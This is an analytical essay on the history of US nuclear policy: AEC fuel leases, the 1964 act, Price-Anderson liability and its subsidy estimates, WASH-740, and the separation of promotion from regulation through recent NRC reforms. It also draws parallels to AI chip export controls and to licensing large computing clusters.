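In return, the customer gave the AEC a good deal of control. Under the Japanese lease, the AEC could raise its fuel prices with 180 days' notice and the rate of the use charge with 30 days' notice. A price increase also applied to fuel the customer already had, so a 10 percent increase would have raised the use charge by 10 percent. The customer had to keep detailed records, take a physical inventory at least once a year and let the AEC check both. It could not transfer the lease without permission. The AEC could end the lease if the customer broke its terms and did not correct the problem within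 30 days of a warning.

The AEC had a reason to keep its prices low, because it wanted people to build reactors. In August 1955 it announced a price of $25 a gram for uranium enriched to 20 percent, and it later cut the price for foreign customers to about $16.

Plutonium that formed in a private reactor also belonged to the government, so when the AEC "purchased" it, the AEC was paying the company for producing it. Under the 1954 Act, the AEC had to consider the material's value for its intended use by the United States, which could include weapons, when setting the payments. It could also guarantee prices for up to seven years. Two of the AEC's scientific advisers, Eugene Wigner and John von Neumann, had favored a commitment to buy plutonium as an incentive for private companies. Without such a commitment, a company could not count on income from the plutonium, since it had no right to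 sell it to anyone else.

### Why Congress gave up the fuel

In March 1963 the AEC asked Congress to end mandatory government ownership of nuclear fuel. Montange (1986), in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*, writes that the agency feared increasingly heavy federal investment in fuel for domestic and foreign utilities. Montange had advised uranium suppliers as a lawyer, but he bases this account on the congressional hearings.

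The concern was reasonable. Utilities ordered roughly fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967. At $10 million a reactor, their fuel would have tied up $500 million of public money, and probably more, since most of them were much larger than the reactor in the example. The government would have earned a modest use charge on this investment while private companies owned the plants.

The AEC also told Congress that private ownership would give utilities greater assurance and so encourage nuclear power. A utility planning to run a reactor for decades could buy fuel at a known price instead of leasing it from an agency that could change the terms. But the utility would have to raise the money to buy the fuel.

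Military demand was falling too. Buck reports that one of President Johnson's first acts was to cut enriched uranium production by 25 percent and order four plutonium reactors shut down. The AEC now needed less plutonium from private reactors and had more reason to find civilian customers for its enrichment plants.

The AEC also wanted to stop buying so much natural uranium. As almost the only customer in the non-communist world, it had accumulated more than the armed forces needed. If utilities owned their fuel, they could buy uranium directly from mining companies, and the AEC could end its purchases without destroying the domestic industry.

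### The 1964 Act

President Johnson signed the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (the 1964 Act) on 26 August 1964. It repealed the rule that the government must own all special nuclear material and allowed licensed companies to own it. Ten years earlier, the Joint Committee had thought Congress would never agree to this.

Congress phased out the leases. The AEC could lease new fuel to power plants until the end of 1970, and existing leases had to end by 30 June 1973. During the transition, *Public Law 88-489*, the text of the 1964 Act, required the AEC to charge commercial licensees for leased material but let it decide whether to charge for research uses.

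The payments for plutonium ended sooner. According to Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), the AEC could guarantee a price only for plutonium delivered before 1 January 1971, and the price could not exceed its estimate of the plutonium's value as reactor fuel. This meant companies could no longer hope to be paid for plutonium's value in a bomb.

From 1 January 1969 the AEC could also enrich customers' own uranium, a service called toll enrichment. A utility bought natural uranium, delivered it to an AEC plant and paid a fee to have it enriched. The fee depended on how much separative work was required, a measure of the effort needed to concentrate the uranium-235. For example, producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 3 percent requires about 5.5 kilograms of natural uranium and 4.3 units of separative work, if the plant's waste contains 0.2 percent uranium-235.

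The AEC first charged $26 a unit, then $28.70, and later proposed $32. For the kilogram in the example, the fee would have risen from about $112 to $138. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that the AEC had raised its estimates of power, interest and plant-improvement costs. It also noted that the $32 price depended on many uncertain assumptions about the following decade.

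The 1964 Act required prices that gave the government "reasonable compensation", but Montange reports that the Joint Committee was willing to let the AEC exclude from its prices the cost of military-built plant capacity that civilian customers did not use. Toll enrichment could therefore receive some public support even after utilities owned their fuel.

The AEC's enrichment plants also gave the government a way to protect American uranium mining companies from foreign competition. The companies feared that cheap imports would ruin them. Dean McGee, chairman of the mining company Kerr-McGee, asked Congress to keep the AEC from enriching foreign uranium for use in American reactors. The State Department warned that such a restriction might violate trade agreements or the government's policy of lowering trade barriers. Congress nevertheless told the AEC to limit its enrichment of foreign uranium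 as far as necessary to maintain "a viable domestic uranium industry".

The AEC's first rules, issued in 1966, banned all enrichment of foreign uranium in the United States for use in American reactors, though utilities could own foreign uranium. In 1974, the AEC decided to phase out the ban between 1978 and 1983.

### What the government kept

A company still needed a license to possess special nuclear material after 1964. Congress stated in the 1964 Act that private ownership did not reduce the AEC's responsibility for national security and public health and safety. The AEC could inspect a company's uranium and restrict its use without owning it.

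The government also kept the enrichment plants. The law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2061*, makes the government the exclusive owner of facilities that produce special nuclear material, except for small research facilities and licensed plants. The exception for licensed plants allowed private enrichment in principle, but Montange wrote in 1986 that the government had always been the only domestic supplier.

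The AEC continued to use this position after it stopped owning the fuel. In the early 1970s it expected nuclear power to grow rapidly and began requiring customers to sign enrichment contracts well before they needed the service. In 1974 it stopped taking new orders. Montange argues that this forced foreign governments to develop their own plants. By the mid-1980s the United States faced competition from Eurodif, a mostly French company, from Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German group, and from the Soviet Union. In 1985 plants available to the non-communist world could perform 41.5 million units of separative work, while demand was about 22 million.

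Canada had avoided the problem by developing a reactor that runs on natural uranium, so only countries that had chosen reactors like the American ones needed enriched uranium.

Owning the fuel gave the AEC some extra control over prices, plutonium and the terms of use. But the possession license and the enrichment monopoly mattered more, because they let the government restrict who could have the material and where they could get it. The AEC kept both powers when the leases ended. It lost much of its influence over foreign customers only after they found other suppliers.

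### Nuclear fuel and AI chips

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, but private companies design, manufacture and own them. A government that wanted to lease them to developers, as the AEC leased fuel, would first have to buy them.

The United States instead controls exports. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, would have extended license requirements to most of the world. It would also have let cloud companies obtain general permission to build large computing clusters abroad if they met security standards and kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

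Export licenses can include financial terms, as the AEC's leases did. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department adopted case-by-case review for such sales in January 2026.

These controls can slow a foreign competitor or make sales conditional on security measures, but they don't restrict what an American company trains on chips in an American data center. They are also hard to enforce after a sale, because buyers can resell chips or rent out access to them over the internet. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips. Verification would be a limited version of the AEC's physical inventories, since it would show where a chip was but not how it was being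 used.

Belfield's proposal to restrict access to large concentrations of chips would cover domestic developers too. The nearest precedent is the system after 1964, when companies owned their fuel but needed a license to possess it. A regulator could similarly license large computing clusters without owning any chips. It would need to set the size threshold carefully, because the same chips also run finished models and scientific simulations, whereas enriched uranium had few civilian uses outside reactors.

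The government would have less control over the supply of advanced AI chips than the AEC had over nuclear fuel. The AEC's enrichment plants were in the United States and belonged to the government. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. American export rules can cover some foreign production because it relies on American technology, but their effect depends on cooperation from other governments. Restrictions also give China a reason to develop its own chips, much as the AEC encouraged foreign enrichment plants when it stopped taking new orders. Better algorithms could reduce the need for advanced chips, as Canada's reactor design removed the need for enrichment.

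A reactor also needs new fuel regularly. The typical large reactor Montange describes replaces a third of its fuel about every 18 months, so a supplier can impose new conditions or stop deliveries while the plant is in use. Chips last for years, but frontier developers keep buying newer ones to train better models, which gives a regulator some continuing influence. A developer cut off from new chips could still run the models it had already trained, and anyone who copied such a model could run it with far fewer chips than it took to train.

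## Price-Anderson: who pays for a reactor accident

Leasing fuel kept a utility's costs down, but the lease terms left the utility to face accident claims alone. In 1957 Congress limited this risk with the Price-Anderson Act, named after Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson of the Joint Committee. The act promised public money for accident victims and capped what anyone would owe them. Critics call it a subsidy that gives owners less reason to run reactors safely. Supporters reply that it guarantees victims money they might never get from an ordinary lawsuit.

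### Why private insurance fell short

Insurers usually base premiums on past losses, and power reactors had almost no operating history. In early 1955 the AEC gave ten insurance executives security clearances so they could study its records and visit its plants. In June they reported that the potential for catastrophe, "although remote", was more serious than anything known in industry. They thought they could insure most damage to the reactor itself much as they insured boilers, but they worried far more about injuries and damage beyond the plant's boundary.

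No insurer could cover such claims alone, so the companies formed three pools. By May 1956 the pools expected to offer $60 million to $65 million in coverage for each installation, according to Mazuzan and Walker. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million.

Utilities at first disagreed about whether they needed more coverage. Consolidated Edison president Hudson Searing told the Joint Committee in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not deter his company from building Indian Point. By March 1956 he said the company would build the reactor but not fuel it until someone solved the problem. General Electric's McCune went further in 1957, saying his company would stop work on the Dresden plant if Congress did not act, and that all its civilian nuclear contracts allowed it to stop.

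Holifield was unimpressed, and said that companies that had campaigned for the right to build reactors were "suddenly becoming a little coy". He suspected that they were bargaining, and there is some evidence for this. When an indemnity bill failed in 1956, industry representatives assured AEC chairman Strauss that the delay would not hold up their reactors. But McCune's threat was credible coming from a supplier, because General Electric could earn only a limited profit on one reactor, while the claims from one accident could have threatened the whole company.

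### What WASH-740 estimated

In July 1956 Anderson asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) how much damage a runaway reactor could do. The AEC assigned the study to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which delivered it the following March. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* soon became known by its document number, WASH-740.

The study described a hypothetical reactor that produced 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity and stood beside a large body of water, about 30 miles from a major city. The reactor had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly a full load of fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms. The study covered three accidents in different weather.

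In the mildest case, everything that escaped from the core would stay inside the containment building, and the public would bear only the cost of evacuation and the loss of the use of some land. In the second, the radioactive gases, the iodine and 1 percent of the strontium would reach the atmosphere and kill between 2 and 900 people. In the worst case, half of all the fission products would escape. Depending on conditions, this would kill between 0 and 3,400 people, injure between 0 and 43,000, and cause between $500,000 and about $7 billion in property damage.

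The researchers said much less about how likely such an accident was. Some experts refused to give numbers. The others put the chance of a major release outside the containment at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The study said these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Using the most pessimistic estimate and assuming 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, the study calculated that a person's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in 50 million. The annual chance of dying in a car accident was about one in 5,000.

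An average of this kind is little help in deciding how much money to set aside, because it comes from a rare accident that could cost billions. A 1965 update raised the worst-case estimate to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

### The 1957 law

The AEC had wanted to indemnify the industry without limit, since nobody could calculate the largest possible loss. Anderson, who had run an insurance agency, thought Congress would never accept "a blank check". James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, chose Anderson's limit of $500 million as the midpoint between zero and a billion dollars.

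The AEC then weakened its own case when Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, testified in May 1956 that the worst accident at a reactor of 100 thermal megawatts would cause $50 million to $200 million in property damage. Anderson asked why $560 million of cover would not be enough. A month later the AEC explained that Libby had measured the reactor's output in heat rather than electricity. It said a plant producing 200 megawatts of electricity could cause up to $900 million in damage, but the committee kept the $560 million figure.

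Democrats kept the bill from a vote in 1956 after losing the fight over government-built reactors. Congress passed it in 1957 with little debate, and Eisenhower signed it on 2 September.

The law required the owner of a large reactor to buy as much private insurance as insurers would sell, which was then about $60 million. The government would pay claims above that amount, up to another $500 million. The law capped total liability at $560 million. If claims exceeded the cap, a court would divide the money among the victims, and Congress could decide whether to add to it.

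The coverage applied to whoever was liable, including the reactor's designer, builder and parts suppliers. Victims would draw on the same fund whether the utility had made an operating error or a manufacturer had sold it a faulty valve. But they still had to win their claims under state law, which could require proving negligence.

Congress had the WASH-740 study when it passed the law. In the study's worst case, the $560 million would have covered 8 percent of the property damage, with nothing left for injuries and deaths. Holifield, the only member of the Joint Committee to oppose the bill, used the study to argue that the government was taking on a risk nobody had measured.

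Anderson also used the bill to change how the AEC licensed reactors. The bill gave a permanent legal basis to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. It required the panel to review every power reactor and publish its reports, and the AEC to hold a public hearing on each application. The AEC disliked these provisions but accepted them to get the indemnity. Holifield proposed an amendment forbidding the AEC to license any reactor that the panel considered unsafe, but the House rejected it overwhelmingly.

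### From public money to shared premiums

In 1966 Congress made it easier for victims to win lawsuits. After a severe release, which the law calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the owner had to give up most of its legal defenses. Victims no longer needed to prove negligence, but they still had to prove that radiation had caused the harm.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. The owner of each large reactor became liable for a retrospective premium, a charge due only if an accident at any plant in the country used up that plant's private insurance. The maximum was initially $5 million per reactor. By late 1982 there were 80 such reactors, so their premiums could provide up to $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, this covered the full $560 million, and the federal indemnity for large reactors ended. American Nuclear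 Insurers' *About Us*, the insurance pool's account of its own history, records this change.

The cap could now rise with the industry's contributions. Congress raised the premium to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and required regular adjustments for inflation. The total reached about $10.7 billion by 2005, according to *Senate Report 109-99*, and $12.8 billion by 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018).

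The government's power to cover new reactors was due to expire in 2025. The NRC recommended extending it by only ten years because companies were starting to deploy new reactor designs, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In 2024, Congress instead extended it by forty years, to the end of 2065. Existing reactors keep their cover for as long as they operate.

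The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts available for an accident at a large reactor.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the plant where the accident happens | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of 95 reactors, up to $158.0 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent on the premiums | The same owners | $0.75 billion |
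| Total | | About $16.3 billion |

The private layer was $450 million until it rose in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. Most of the total depends on how many reactors are running, and it falls by about $166 million for each one that leaves the system. Victims might also have to wait, because an owner need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. At that rate, the industry would provide about $2.3 billion a year and take seven years to pay the full premiums.

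Consumer prices have risen more than elevenfold since 1957, which would make WASH-740's $7 billion about $80 billion today. The present cap would cover only a fifth of that, though this is a larger share than in 1957. Congress has promised to review any accident that exceeds the cap and provide full compensation, but the law does not specify a source of money, and a future Congress could refuse to pay.

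The original arrangement survives for reactors below 100 megawatts. A plant with six of the 77-megawatt reactors designed by NuScale would need a single insurance policy of at most $74 million. The government would pay claims above that, up to the old limit of $560 million, and the owner would pay no retrospective premiums. A new, untested design would get the most public help, as in 1957.

The government also still indemnifies the Department of Energy's contractors at its own nuclear sites for all their liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, although it can fine them for breaking safety rules.

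### Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group

In the 1970s, people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the cap in court, arguing that it would take their property without fair compensation. A federal district court agreed in 1977. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977) summarizes the court's view that the law irrationally placed the cost of accidents on a few citizens. The court also found that the law tended to encourage irresponsibility about safety and gave victims nothing in return for the limit.

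The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this ruling in 1978. It first held that the residents could sue even though no accident had happened, because the plants would have immediate effects on their surroundings and Duke could not have finished them without the law's protection. That finding also helped the law's defenders, because if private companies would not build without a cap, then the cap was a rational way to get them to build.

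Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion treated the law as ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational. Any cap would have been somewhat arbitrary, but experts considered an accident with losses above this one very unlikely, and Congress had promised to act if one occurred. The justices also rejected the finding that the cap encouraged irresponsibility. The cap did not change the safety review required of every plant, and the utility would probably suffer the largest loss if its reactor failed.

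In the Court's view, victims got an assured fund in return and, after a severe release, did not have to prove fault. Without the law they could sue for any amount, but a ruined utility might have little left to pay them. This is a good argument for a guaranteed fund but a weaker one for limiting victims to it, since Congress could have guaranteed the same $560 million and still let them pursue the company's remaining assets.

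### Three Mile Island

Nine months after the decision, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurance pools had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. Later they paid lost wages to more than 600 people and families and settled a lawsuit over local economic losses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total for claims and litigation at about $71 million.

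That accident has produced more claims under the law than any other, and the total cost was about half of the first layer. No American commercial reactor accident has cost more than that layer covers.

After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers promptly paid thousands of small claims from people who had left their homes. People who said radiation had made them ill received much less. The NRC decided that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," so the owner kept its ordinary legal defenses. After years of litigation, the courts dismissed the remaining injury claims because the plaintiffs could not show that they had received harmful doses. No accident has yet drawn on the larger layers of Price-Anderson coverage.

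### How large is the subsidy?

A reactor owner's subsidy is the value of the claims it would otherwise have to pay or insure against. The government has paid little so far, but a promise to cover a rare disaster has value even in years without one. Economists have to estimate that value because nobody sells unlimited nuclear insurance.

The best-known estimate of the subsidy comes from Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell's *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990). They used the premiums for the first layer of private insurance to infer the chance of larger losses, and estimated the subsidy at about $60 million a year per reactor before 1982 and about $22 million under the higher cap of 1988. In a 1998 comment, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes disputed how the paper had derived the probabilities of very large losses, and recalculated the two figures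 as about $13 million and $2.3 million. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at only about $600,000 a year per reactor.

For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs for the equivalent of 8,000 hours a year at full power, the three later figures come to about 2.8, 0.3 and 0.08 mills per kilowatt-hour. The first could affect a utility's choice between nuclear power and coal, while the last would hardly affect it.

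Some of the difference reflects changes in the law and in prices. By 2008 the industry had to cover more than $10 billion, so the uncovered risk being valued was smaller. But Dubin and Rothwell's estimate differs from Heyes and Liston-Heyes's by a factor of almost ten under the same cap, because they assume different probabilities for accidents nobody has seen.

The figures from 1957 show how much this assumption matters. A $7 billion accident would have exceeded the owner's private insurance by $6.94 billion. The expected uncovered loss was about $69,000 a year if the annual chance of such an accident was one in 100,000, and about $7 a year if it was one in a billion. Both probabilities came from WASH-740's experts.

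Insurance prices lead to a far higher figure. In 1957 the pools charged at least $1,000 a year for each $1 million of cover at a power reactor. At that rate, $6.94 billion of cover would have cost $6.94 million a year. Premiums also pay for smaller accidents, the insurers' expenses and a margin for uncertainty, so an estimate based on them will tend to be too high. An estimate based on engineers' probabilities will be too low if the engineers are overconfident.

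The government's charge was small on all but the most optimistic of these views. The government collected $30 a year per thermal megawatt, or $15,000 for a reactor like the one in WASH-740. Insurers would have charged at least $500,000 for the same $500 million of cover.

A low estimate is also compatible with General Electric's threat to withdraw. An accident with an expected cost of $7 a year can still bankrupt a company if it happens, and a cautious board may refuse that risk at any ordinary profit. The indemnity may therefore have been decisive for the companies even if it cost the government little. The nuclear industry still calls the liability limits a prerequisite for new American reactors.

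### Does the cap make owners less careful?

Critics say capping liability makes reactor owners less careful. Holifield warned in 1956 that the bill would let companies take undue risks with public safety. He wanted reactors built on isolated government sites until engineers knew more. He also noted that "hardheaded insurance companies" had declined to cover the full risk.

One reply is that insurers would make owners careful. The insurance pools based the price of the first $1 million of cover on each reactor's type, use, size, location and containment, then charged less for each further million. Their first quotations, in February 1957, were $130,000 a year for Yankee in rural Massachusetts and $250,000 for Dresden near Chicago. They were also developing inspection procedures at the time.

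Insurers still price each site's policy separately, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the NRC. Under a plan that began in 1957, owners can get back part of their premiums when the industry's losses stay low.

These prices probably have a modest effect on safety. Dresden's quotation came to less than 0.2 mills per kilowatt-hour, so even halving it would have paid for few safety improvements. The refunds depend on the whole industry's record, which weakens the reward for one careful owner. Insurers also have no reason to price losses above $500 million, where their share now ends. Above that, the retrospective premium is the same for every large reactor, however safe it is.

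The shared premiums give owners a reason to watch each other, because an accident at one plant could cost every other owner up to $166 million per reactor. After Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. But the utilities also feared stricter regulation and the loss of public support, so it is hard to say how much the premiums influenced their decision.

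A stronger reply is that the owner has a great deal to lose anyway. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, roughly fourteen times what the pools paid in claims and legal costs, and the owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months. Insurance covered only part of this. The accident gave some support to the Supreme Court's point about the utility's own losses within a year of the ruling. But it also showed that the risk of such losses does not guarantee careful operation, since the owner had faced that risk from the day the plant opened.

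Removing the cap might add little to these incentives, because bankruptcy would still limit what many companies could pay. Japan's law sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the Fukushima disaster still happened in 2011, and the government had to intervene financially as damages passed $90 billion. United States law would cap liability for a similar accident involving three reactors at $47.8 billion. Unlimited liability would, however, give a very wealthy company more reason to take care.

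Nobody can measure the cap's effect on American safety directly, because every commercial reactor since 1957 has operated under it. The insurers never thought premiums could replace regulation. In 1955 they called it "absolutely necessary" that an expert safety committee keep reviewing reactors and that strict standards remain a condition of licensing. If they were right, the safety of indemnifying reactor owners, or AI developers, depends on the licensing that comes with it.

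## One agency as promoter and regulator

In 1955, insurers counted on strict licensing to keep reactors safe. The AEC issued the licenses, but it also spent public money to get companies to build reactors, and its chairmen regularly told Congress how well the industry was doing. It therefore had reasons of its own not to refuse a license.

### The AEC's case for keeping both roles

AEC officials did not think the two roles conflicted. An accident could destroy the new industry or set it back years, so anyone who wanted nuclear power to grow had to care about safety. They also worried about regulating too much. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

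Expertise was also scarce. In 1956 the AEC allowed construction of the Fermi breeder reactor to begin despite its own expert panel's doubts, and the Joint Committee asked its staff whether to split the agency. The staff advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people.

The AEC's argument is stronger over decades than from year to year. A serious accident was a remote possibility, while Congress was already threatening to build reactors itself if companies did not. Walker and Wellock write that officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the plants. The NRC employed both men as historians, which may have influenced their judgment that promotion and regulation were incompatible in one agency, but they are fairly generous to the AEC. They say its early rules reflected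 the best science available, and that it considered promotion more urgent than safety, though not more important.

### The internal separation of 1961

In 1961 the AEC tried to separate promotion from regulation without dividing the agency. It moved the regulatory staff from the general manager, who ran the development programs, to a director of regulation who reported directly to the five commissioners. The staff no longer worked for the manager whose projects it had to judge. But the commissioners still oversaw both development and regulation, and could overrule the regulators.

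The regulatory staff then fell far behind as reactor orders surged. The AEC could not find enough qualified people, so the backlog does not prove neglect. How the agency spent its research money is better evidence of its priorities.

### Emergency cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel is still decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. Experts had trusted the containment buildings of small reactors to hold the radioactivity even after a meltdown. By 1966 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the AEC's panel of outside experts, doubted that containment would work for the much larger reactors utilities were ordering.

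The AEC set up a task force at the committee's urging. It reported in October 1967 that a meltdown was unlikely, but that molten fuel could break through the containment if emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended heavily on cooling systems that engineers had barely tested. The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho, but weak management, a design change and funding cuts kept delaying it. The AEC also took money from this project and from other safety research on light-water reactors to pay for its breeder program. The ACRS and the regulatory staff complained, but they did not control the research budget.

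In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of that water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too different from a real reactor to show that real cooling systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the AEC's methods for analyzing such accidents.

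The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Richard Nixon to support the breeder reactor, and utilities were demanding faster licensing. In June 1971 the AEC published interim standards for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The standards would force some plants to run at lower power. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, called them vague and meaningless, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of these doubts.

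The AEC then held public hearings to settle the question for all plants at once. The hearings began in early 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. The testimony revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the interim standards.

The final rule made only small changes to those standards, though Walker and Wellock consider them important. The AEC's regulators had apparently made no gross technical error. The secrecy and haste did more damage, because they supported the critics' claim that the AEC was protecting reactor sales and the breeder reactor.

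### Calvert Cliffs and the environment

Nuclear plants also released warm water into rivers and lakes, which could harm fish. The AEC argued that the 1954 Act let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed bills to give it authority over warm water, the AEC opposed them unless fossil-fuel plants had to meet the same conditions. It feared that the cost of cooling equipment would put nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage. An agency responsible only for safety would have had much less reason to worry about nuclear power's competitiveness.

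The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC read the law narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' assessments, consider environmental issues at hearings only if someone raised them, and postpone all such reviews until March 1971. Its overworked staff expected full reviews to cause long delays.

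Environmentalists challenged these rules over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act".

James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, decided not to appeal. In October he told industry groups not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles" and said it would act as a referee. In June the AEC had also proposed cutting permitted radioactive releases from plants by a factor of about 100, over the industry's protests. An agency with both roles could evidently restrain the industry when courts, critics or a new chairman pushed it to.

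The AEC still could not win back public trust. In 1970, without studying the site thoroughly, it had announced plans to store highly radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine. The state geologist and other scientists objected, and by 1972 they had turned out to be right.

### The split of 1974

Critics said that letting the AEC regulate nuclear power was like letting a fox guard the henhouse. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon also wanted to divide the agency, but so that a separate one could concentrate on licensing and approve plants faster. Supporters and critics of nuclear power could therefore back the same reform for opposite reasons.

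The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the AEC's development work to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC took over licensing and safety, along with the AEC's regulatory staff, so the people with the final say on safety no longer had a reactor program to promote.

### Whether separation solved the problem

The accident at Three Mile Island happened four years later. President Jimmy Carter appointed John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to lead a commission to investigate it. The Kemeny Commission concluded in October 1979 that the NRC, with its existing organization, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety, and that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived the split.

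Other failures had less to do with promotion, and an independent regulator could still make them. The NRC had expected a serious loss of cooling water to begin with a large broken pipe, an assumption that the long dispute over emergency cooling probably reinforced. At Three Mile Island, a small valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on.

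The NRC's response to the accident is better evidence for separation. The agency stopped granting operating licenses for almost a year, tightened operator training and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. The AEC might have done the same under similar pressure, but it would have had to slow an industry it was also promoting.

Separation may also make a regulator too cautious. The public will blame officials for an accident at a plant they approved, but rarely for one that was never built. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the largest American nuclear operator, complained of delay and "silly questions" in NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* (2026) blames an inefficient process under which only two reactors began operating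 in nearly 40 years.

That figure is weak evidence against the NRC, because a regulator cannot license plants that nobody wants to build. Orders had collapsed by 1975 for largely financial reasons, and utilities placed none between 1978 and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The NRC did approve plants that utilities had already started building, giving full-power licenses to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980. Slow reviews may have discouraged later orders, but the number of new reactors is not enough to tell how much.

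### Reforming the NRC since 2024

Congress accepted part of the industry's complaint in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which was meant to modernize licensing and encourage new types of reactor. Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy. The NRC still had to ensure safety, but Congress had again made its nuclear regulator partly responsible for the industry's growth.

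President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, went much further. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order suggested that the NRC's hourly fees and long reviews served to "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development". It set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and directed the NRC to consider economic and national-security benefits as well as safety. It also gave the NRC 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide on the continued operation of existing ones.

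The NRC has since become faster. It finished its review of the Robinson plant's license renewal in less than a year and gave TerraPower the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades. These results do not show whether it has become less careful, because no reactor licensed under its new rules has a safety record yet.

One of those rules changes the hearings at which opponents can challenge a license. The NRC used to hold these hearings after its staff finished the technical review, but they will now start soon after a board accepts an objection. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the NRC hopes to finish most cases in about a year. The agency dropped a proposal to restrict representation by non-lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

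Radiation rules are changing too. The NRC has long required plants to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limits. The order directed the NRC to reconsider this principle. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, points out that the NRC's new licensing rules for advanced reactors, issued in March 2026, omit the phrase and refer to its general radiation standards instead. The NRC then proposed to revise those standards, and in August it refused Senator Patty Murray's request to extend the 45-day comment period.

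In November 2026 the NRC moved to adopt a rule that would limit the ACRS to reviews required by law and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule would also end the committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and its ability to recommend new rules and receive an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman supports the change. But the ACRS was the first to warn the AEC about meltdowns in large reactors, and it objected when the AEC diverted money from safety research. The NRC could still ask for the committee's advice on such matters, but an agency is unlikely to ask about a problem it has overlooked.

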